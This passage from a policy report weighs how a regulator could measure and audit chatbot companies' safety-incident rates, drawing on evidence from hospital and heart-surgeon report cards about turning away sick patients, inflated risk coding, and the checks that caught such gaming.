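The result applies to the algorithm together with the remote nurses, the training and the round-the-clock response teams. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits workflow and staff collaboration as well as the electronic tools. Two other studies that Escobar cites suggest an alert alone achieves less. A smaller randomised trial of automated alerts found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths. At another hospital, an automated score changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions, and the nurses largely ignored it. A hospital that bought only Kaiser's algorithm might see no benefit, just as a chatbot company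 might get worse results than its rivals from the same model.

More studies are using staggered designs. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers several Korean hospitals, and *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a plan for six units of one American hospital. Doctors at the American hospital see patients in many units each day, so they may bring new habits into units that are still waiting for the system. That would make the system look less effective than it is.

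### What a regulator could require

Kaiser had neither the technical means nor the approval to randomise individual patients. A chatbot company can assign versions to users far more easily, but it has to plan the comparison before the release. A regulator could require a large deployer to:

- record which model and version each user had on each day, and keep the conversations that came before an incident;
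- give major changes to a random share of users first, and leave a random group on the old version for some months unless it is clearly more dangerous;
- file the outcomes and the method of analysis before the release;
- report at least one outcome that the chatbot could not have affected;
- pay for several independent reviewers to read each serious case, without telling them the company's ratio.

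Companies like A are too small to learn much about incidents from their own trials. If many of them use the same model, its developer could give a new version to a random selection of users across all the companies. Ten companies with A's record would together have about 50 incidents a year, enough for a roughly even chance of detecting within a year that the new version had halved the rate. The regulator could also compare the ten companies while they ran the same version, to see whether any did worse than the model alone could explain.

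## How provider report cards have failed

A company that knows how a regulator will calculate its O/E ratio can lower the ratio without making anything safer. Hospitals and surgeons have been able to do the same since New York began publishing heart surgery results in 1990. Some surgeons turned away sick patients, and some hospitals probably recorded patients as sicker than they were. Publishing the results may also have saved lives, though researchers disagree about how much of the improvement in survival it caused.

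### Turning away the sickest patients

Risk adjustment protects a surgeon who accepts very sick patients, because each one raises the expected number of deaths. But it covers only the risks that the database records. Suppose a surgeon has 100 ordinary patients, with 2.2 expected deaths, and could accept ten more, each with a 10% chance of dying according to the model. If the surgeon can see that their real chance is 20%, accepting them adds two deaths on average but only one expected death. The ratio of actual to expected deaths then rises from 1.0 to about 1.3.

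*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two more reasons why surgeons may avoid such patients. A few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation even if the adjustment is right on average. A poor surgeon may also do almost as well as a skilled one with healthy patients, and so can hide a lack of skill by treating only those.

Dranove and colleagues looked for this behaviour in New York and in Pennsylvania, which began publishing bypass death rates in November 1992. A study of surgical patients alone would miss anyone surgeons had refused, so the researchers used Medicare records of about 1.77 million heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, report cards should hardly affect who enters this group. The researchers then compared changes in the two states with changes in the rest of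 the country.

Judging by their hospital use in the previous year, bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4% to 5% less ill relative to the trend elsewhere, but heart attack patients as a whole did not. The ranges below come from two assumptions about when the report cards took effect in New York.

| Change after report cards, in percentage points | Patients with no hospital stay in the previous year | Patients with at least one |
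|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery within a year | +0.8 to +1.4 | about 0 |
| Angioplasty within a year | −1.0 to −1.7 (not significant) | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure within a year | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Death within a year | +0.1 to +0.4 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) to +0.8 |

Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards made patients worse off, at least in the short run. The strongest evidence is the rise in heart failure, since only about 9% of the sicker patients would normally have returned to hospital with it.

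It is less clear how the report cards caused that rise. Sicker patients were about as likely to have bypass surgery as before, but they had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon, and hospitals were slower to start treatment. When the researchers compared the two states only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, however, bypass surgery among sicker patients fell by about 1 point. Only two states published results of this kind, so any other change in their hospitals in the early 1990s could also have affected the figures. One benefit was that teaching hospitals began to treat a sicker group of heart attack patients, who may have done better there.

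Surveys of surgeons and cardiologists give strong evidence that report cards led some of them to avoid high-risk patients. Normand and Shahian cite a survey in which 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. In New York, 62% had refused at least one high-risk patient in the past year for fear of public reporting. *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates* (Robeznieks, 2005) reports that almost 80% of the New York cardiologists who answered another survey said published death rates had influenced their decisions about angioplasty for high-risk patients. Leivaditis and colleagues report that 66% of New York surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, an operation whose results the state didn't publish.

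The surgeons may have been wrong to fear that accepting high-risk patients would hurt their ratings. Normand and Shahian mention an analysis of New York's data which suggests that the risk adjustment protected surgeons who did so. But surgeons who distrust the adjustment may still turn these patients away.

Transplant programmes have even more scope to avoid risk, because they decide which patients join the waiting list and which donor organs to accept. A programme with a poor rating could improve its figures by refusing riskier patients and organs. The death of a patient it refused would not count as a failed transplant, so a regulator would also have to follow people who were waiting or had been turned away.

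### When New York stopped counting shock patients

Angioplasty provides a second test. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) studied nearly 98,000 Medicare heart attack patients. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in three states that published results had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in seven nearby states that didn't. Overall death rates did not differ. Cardiovascular Business' *PCI use drops in states with public reporting* raises the possibility that doctors had become better at recognising when the procedure would be futile.

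Massachusetts began publishing report cards during the study, so Joynt and colleagues could compare the state before and after. Its angioplasty rate went from 40.6% to 41.1%, while the rate in states without publication rose from 41.8% to 45.6%. If publication had an effect in Massachusetts, it was to keep the rate from rising as much as it did in those states.

The evidence on deaths conflicts. The American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015) summarises a study in which heart attack patients had 21% higher odds of dying in hospital in states with public reporting than in other states. The odds were 30% higher for patients who had no angioplasty and 29% lower for those who had one. If doctors refused angioplasty to the sickest patients, that alone could produce the split, because the patients most likely to die would move from the treated group to the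 untreated group. Refusals could raise the overall odds only if they harmed patients, but the 21% could also reflect differences between states that are unrelated to public reporting.

In 2006, New York stopped counting angioplasty patients with cardiogenic shock (sudden failure of the heart) in its public report cards. According to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016), McCabe and colleagues found that after the change, patients with cardiogenic shock were 28% more likely to receive angioplasty in New York and 9% more likely in four other states. Their adjusted risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the other four states.

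Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, found a similar rise in New York, from 31.1% to 40.7% of shock patients. But in Michigan, which never published results, the rate rose more, from 41.2% to 57.8%. Relative to the comparison states, New York's rate rose by about 17% in the first study and fell by about 7% in the second. Excluding shock patients from the report cards may have helped, but the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. In both studies, New York still treated a smaller share of these patients than the comparison states did.

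More recent rates of invasive treatment are much higher. *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Adi, Ramsis and colleagues, 2025) covers patients with shock after a major type of heart attack at 11 hospitals from 2016 to 2022. Doctors treated 87% of them invasively. The most common reasons in the notes for not treating the rest this way were uncertainty about brain damage, the wishes of the patient or family, and other illnesses. Adi and colleagues think fear of risk still plays a part. That would be hard to confirm from the notes, since few doctors would write down that they were protecting a rating.

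### Changing the records

Recording more risk factors is easier than turning patients away. In the Massachusetts model for bypass surgery, the odds of death are 2.55 times as high for an urgent operation as for a planned one, and 34% of patients had planned operations. If a hospital recorded half of its planned operations as urgent, its expected deaths would rise by about 13% (ignoring other risk factors), and a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1.13 would fall to 1.0.

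Normand and Shahian cite work from 1995 on the inflation of recorded patient risk in New York. If every hospital inflated risk equally, none would gain on its rivals. But the state's risk-adjusted death rate would fall, at least if analysts kept the old weights for each risk factor, and the report cards would seem to be saving lives. More complete records would have the same effect, so a rise in recorded risk doesn't prove dishonesty.

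*Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) proposes ranking providers to decide which to investigate first. The ranking uses an estimate of how much each provider affects the diagnoses on record, after adjusting for differences between the people they serve. In an exploratory test on American data, states with more for-profit healthcare, which experts already suspected of encouraging inflated diagnoses, tended to rank higher. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, and differences in the quality of care could also explain them. A regulator could use such a ranking to choose which providers to audit, but it would not be sufficient grounds for punishing them.

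English hospitals had another option. Some mortality ratios treat a palliative-care code as a sign that a patient was likely to die, so adding the code raises the expected count. Suppose a hospital has 59 deaths where the model predicts 50, and the model gives certain very ill patients a 15% chance of dying without the code and 60% with it. Adding the code to 20 of them raises the expected count by 9, and the ratio falls from 1.18 to 1.0. (These figures are invented.)

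*Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* reports that the share of British deaths recorded under palliative care rose drastically between 2006 and 2013, and treats the rise as evidence that hospitals were adjusting their ratios. Hospitals may also have expanded palliative care or started to record it properly. The national trend can't show which explanation is right, but an auditor could find out by checking whether patients with the palliative-care code had seen a palliative-care team.

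A surgeon can also move an operation out of the published category. Suppose a state publishes results only for simple bypass operations. A surgeon who expects a bad outcome can add a trivial second procedure, such as closing a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart, and the case is then classified as "bypass plus other". Massachusetts therefore counts that combination as a simple bypass.

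A ratio that counted only deaths in hospital would also have missed two increases reported in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*. In a study of heart attack patients, deaths after discharge rose by 3.0 percentage points, but total deaths within 30 days didn't change significantly, so deaths seem to have moved from the hospital to the weeks afterwards. For stroke, total deaths within 30 days rose by 4.3 points.

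### Four measures of the same hospitals

Even an honest hospital's rating may depend on which vendor's formula the state buys. In 2008 Massachusetts asked researchers to assess four commercial measures of hospital-wide mortality. The Harvard Gazette's *Mixed messages* reports that each vendor received the same three years of data, covering 2.5 million discharges from 83 hospitals.

By one measure, 28 hospitals had higher mortality than expected in 2006, but 12 of those 28 had lower mortality than expected by at least one other measure. Part of the disagreement must come from the vendors' choice of patients, because one excluded 5% of discharges and another excluded 72%.

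Nobody could tell which of the four measures was right, because there was no independent measure of quality to compare them with. The researchers told the state that they couldn't recommend any of them. They blamed the idea of a hospital-wide death rate more than any vendor's technique, and preferred separate rates for common conditions such as heart attack and stroke. A single ratio covering every kind of harm from a chatbot would probably have the same weakness. A regulator could test for this before publishing anything by giving several teams identical records and comparing their lists of high-risk companies.

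### Did publishing results save lives?

Once New York began to collect and publish results for bypass surgery, the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to Leivaditis and colleagues. The rate fell at the best, middling and worst providers alike.

Inflated risk factors could account for some of that fall. Studies of Medicare patients provide a check that doesn't depend on New York's own figures. One, reported in California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, found that bypass deaths fell 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationwide. New York's rate therefore ended up about 17% lower than if it had followed the national trend.

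Publication may not have caused all of that improvement. Northern New England achieved a similar improvement with confidential feedback, and another comparison found little difference between the falls in death rates in New York and Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time. The first Massachusetts report card, published in 2004, showed a 2002 death rate among the lowest that any state had reported. New York hospitals also had to collect and examine their results before publication, which alone may have led some of them to improve.

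The best evidence that publication itself helped comes from hospitals that got bad ratings. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, used New York data from 1991 to 1999 to compare each hospital with its own earlier record. Before the state first flagged them for high mortality, these hospitals averaged an adjusted death rate of 3.82%. The rate was about 1.2 percentage points lower in the year after the flag, and the improvement lasted three years.

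Some of New York's improvement was probably a return to normal after bad luck. The state published its figures two or three years late, so the worst of the bad luck may have passed before publication, but the earlier average still includes it. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* reports that in Cleveland, which had its own scheme, a hospital's outlier status had no significant relation to later changes in mortality. The death rate at the worst hospitals there fell by 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 2.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the Cleveland data are consistent with an improvement as large as New York's.

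Patients don't seem to have driven the improvement. Normand and Shahian cite surveys in which few Pennsylvania patients knew their surgeon's rating before surgery, and only 38% of New York cardiologists said report cards had substantially changed their referrals. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral* found that in 2011, after two decades of publication, almost all of the state's cardiologists knew about the report cards but made little use of them.

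Patients might have done well to use the report cards. In a study described in MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*, patients had about half the risk of death with higher-rated surgeons or hospitals, yet ratings had no effect on hospitals' market share. Cutler and colleagues did find that newly flagged hospitals lost about 5 of their roughly 50 bypass patients a month in the first year. Nearly all of those patients were relatively healthy, and the number of high-risk patients didn't fall, which is some evidence that badly rated hospitals didn't respond by refusing the sick.

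Bad ratings may have mainly influenced the surgeons who received them. Of the surgeons in the lowest-rated quarter, 20% stopped practising, compared with 5% of better-rated surgeons. A chatbot regulator shouldn't count on parents to read a table of ratios, and would do better to make sure the company's managers and engineers read it.

### Safeguards and their side effects

Massachusetts tried hard to prevent gaming before it published its first report card. It checked hospitals' submissions against state records and death registrations, and sent out 114 reports of data problems. Auditors then reviewed 500 cases, including every death. Three senior heart surgeons read another 724 charts, concentrating on the risk factors with the largest weights and on operations in the "plus other" category. They made 835 changes, each with the agreement of all three. Because the surgeons chose charts where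 errors would matter most, this isn't a typical error rate, but it suggests that a regulator can't accept such data unchecked.

Excluding extreme cases gives doctors less reason to refuse them, but it also creates a new reason to exaggerate, because recording a dying patient as being in shock removes the patient from the count. The exclusion would also be a poor rule for chatbots, because how a company treats users in the most severe distress is one of the things a regulator most needs to measure.

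Confidential feedback avoids some of the pressure of public reporting. In northern New England, heart surgery teams visited each other's hospitals and shared what worked, and *Cardiac surgery report cards* calls this approach highly effective there. But the approach depends on hospitals wanting to improve. At Bristol, concerns went unaddressed for years, and the inquiry recommended publishing results for individual consultants.

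Report cards still differ in whether they rate individual surgeons or whole programmes. In Britain, heart surgeons were the first to have their individual results published, in 2004. *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* reports that the health service later extended the policy to ten specialties. Leivaditis and colleagues, writing in August 2026, count Britain among the few countries that still name surgeons. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, whose database covers about 95% of American heart surgery programmes, gives its star ratings to whole programmes. Those ratings combine deaths with major complications and some measures of process, so a single death affects them less. Pennsylvania's report cards have scored individual surgeons, but only those with at least 30 bypass operations in the period, according to *Comparing the Impact of Online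 Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*.

### What AI deployers might do

The predictions in this table are inferences from hospitals, not findings about AI companies.

| What happened in hospitals | Prediction for AI deployers (inference) | Check a regulator could run |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons refused sick patients | Companies close or refuse the accounts of vulnerable users | Keep counting incidents among removed users for a year, and open test accounts that mention a past crisis |
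| Recorded risk factors increased | Companies record more users as minors or as vulnerable | Apply the old classification method to a sample of new users |
| Surgeons could move operations into an unpublished category | Companies relabel incidents as misuse, testing or a fault in another product | Have independent reviewers read a random sample of the excluded cases |
| Databases missed cases | Companies keep fewer logs or weaken their detectors | Send scripted crisis conversations and see how many the company finds |
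| Deaths moved from the hospital to the weeks after discharge | Companies pass risky uses to other firms | Count an incident against every service the person used in the previous 30 days |
| Surgeons with few operations got no score | Companies split a service to stay below the minimum volume | Combine services that share an owner or user accounts |

A deployer could change its ratio a lot by turning users away. In the invented example, 84 of Deployer B's 100 incidents involve minors, where the baseline predicts 24. If B barred minors, it would have 16 incidents and 16 expected, and its ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.0. A regulator might want this result, depending on what happens to the minors. The ban worked if they have 24 incidents in the following year, but if they have 84 while using a rival's chatbot, B has only moved the harm. The regulator therefore has to follow the whole group,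 including the minors B barred, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients.

A company could also remove people whose risk the regulator can't see. Suppose 5% of B's users have been through a mental health crisis, which makes them ten times as likely as other users to come to harm, and the adjustment doesn't account for these crises. These users make up about 34% of incidents but only 5% of the expected count. If B closed their accounts, its ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7, but the remaining users would be no safer.

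Relabelling is easier to catch. With 40 expected incidents, B has to report fewer than 52 to avoid a flag, so it would have to relabel at least 49 of its 100. If it hid them among 1,000 excluded cases, a reviewer who read 60 of the excluded cases at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. One mislabelled case would be weak evidence of deliberate relabelling, but it would justify reading the rest of the excluded cases.

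Missing logs are harder to deal with because the regulator may have no records to read. It could run 200 scripted conversations from test accounts and estimate the share that B detects to within about 7 percentage points, provided B can't recognise the accounts. The regulator could also set a minimum period for keeping logs and, as Massachusetts did with hospitals, require companies to document or correct any problem with their data.

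Under the 30-day rule for services that pass users to each other, two companies may both count the same incident, so the regulator must remove duplicates before adding up totals. The baseline also has to cover the same 30 days after use, or every company will look worse than it is. But without such a rule, a company could send anyone in distress to a partner's support chatbot and keep any resulting incidents off its own record.

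A deployer could exploit the weakness of small samples by splitting its service. If Deployer B divided itself into 20 equal companies, each would average 5 incidents against the 2 expected at the baseline rate. Deployer A had that same record and narrowly avoided being flagged. If the regulator rated only companies with at least 5 expected incidents, none of the 20 would be rated, even though together they would still have 100 incidents against an expected 40.

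To test any of these predictions, a regulator needs to know what companies' records looked like before the ratios became public. It could collect at least a year of data before publication and share each company's results only with that company. If the share of vulnerable users or the number of logged incidents then jumped at publication, auditors could investigate that jump first.
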